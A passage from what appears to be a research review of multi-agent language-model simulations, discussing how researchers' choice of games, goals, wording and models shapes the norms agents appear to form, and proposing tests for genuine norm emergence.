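The experiment shows little about trade-offs, though. Four of the six agents are always eliminated, so survival cannot exceed one third. The general principles and the evolved rules both reached that limit without conflict, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from productivity. The evolved rules also had 30 rounds of feedback from the simulation, while the general principles had none. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) sets a harder test, in which two factions with opposing objectives take turns rewriting their rules against each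 other.

### Who supplies the game and the goal

In these experiments, the researchers decide what agents can do and what counts as success, and sometimes suggest what the rules should achieve. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), the prompt that invites agents to amend their constitution includes the question of whether the rules could "better balance survival and productivity". This is similar to the objection in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that stated payoffs largely determine the results.

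Rehm's results show that wording can have a large effect. In the harshest condition, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

One reply is that laboratory experiments with people also specify payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* accepts this but points out that researchers know a lot about what people value outside the laboratory, and very little about any preferences language models have before an experiment begins.

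The same game can produce different norms with different models. In a donation game by Vallinder and Hughes, every agent's goal was to end with as many units as possible. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those run by GPT-4o. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents had to agree on how to distribute income before they knew their own place in society. Like the groups of people in the original experiment, they favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum, but their choices were more uniform. The results also changed with the language model and the language of the agents' character descriptions. The norms therefore depend on the model and the language as well as the game, and researchers choose all three.

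Some studies do not state a payoff. In a simulation by Takata et al., agents learned only that a bar existed, and some left when it became crowded, "for the collective good". However, the crowded bar is a well-known puzzle in game theory, so the agents' behaviour may reflect the model's training text.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for whether a group has formed a norm of its own. Behaviour must become more uniform, the uniformity must depend, at least at first, on how agents react to each other, and similar groups must be able to settle on different norms. CRSEC's town passes the first test. Ren and colleagues did not try the second, which would require preventing residents from correcting each other. All five runs produced the same three norms, so there is no evidence that the town would pass the third. Every run used the same entrepreneurs, so the researchers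 may have determined these norms when they wrote the character descriptions.

Supplying the goal is less of a problem for an engineer, since a traffic system is supposed to serve objectives that someone chose. It is more of a problem when the instructions are loose, as when a purchasing agent has to "get a good deal" and also be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. None of these experiments shows which rules such agents would write.
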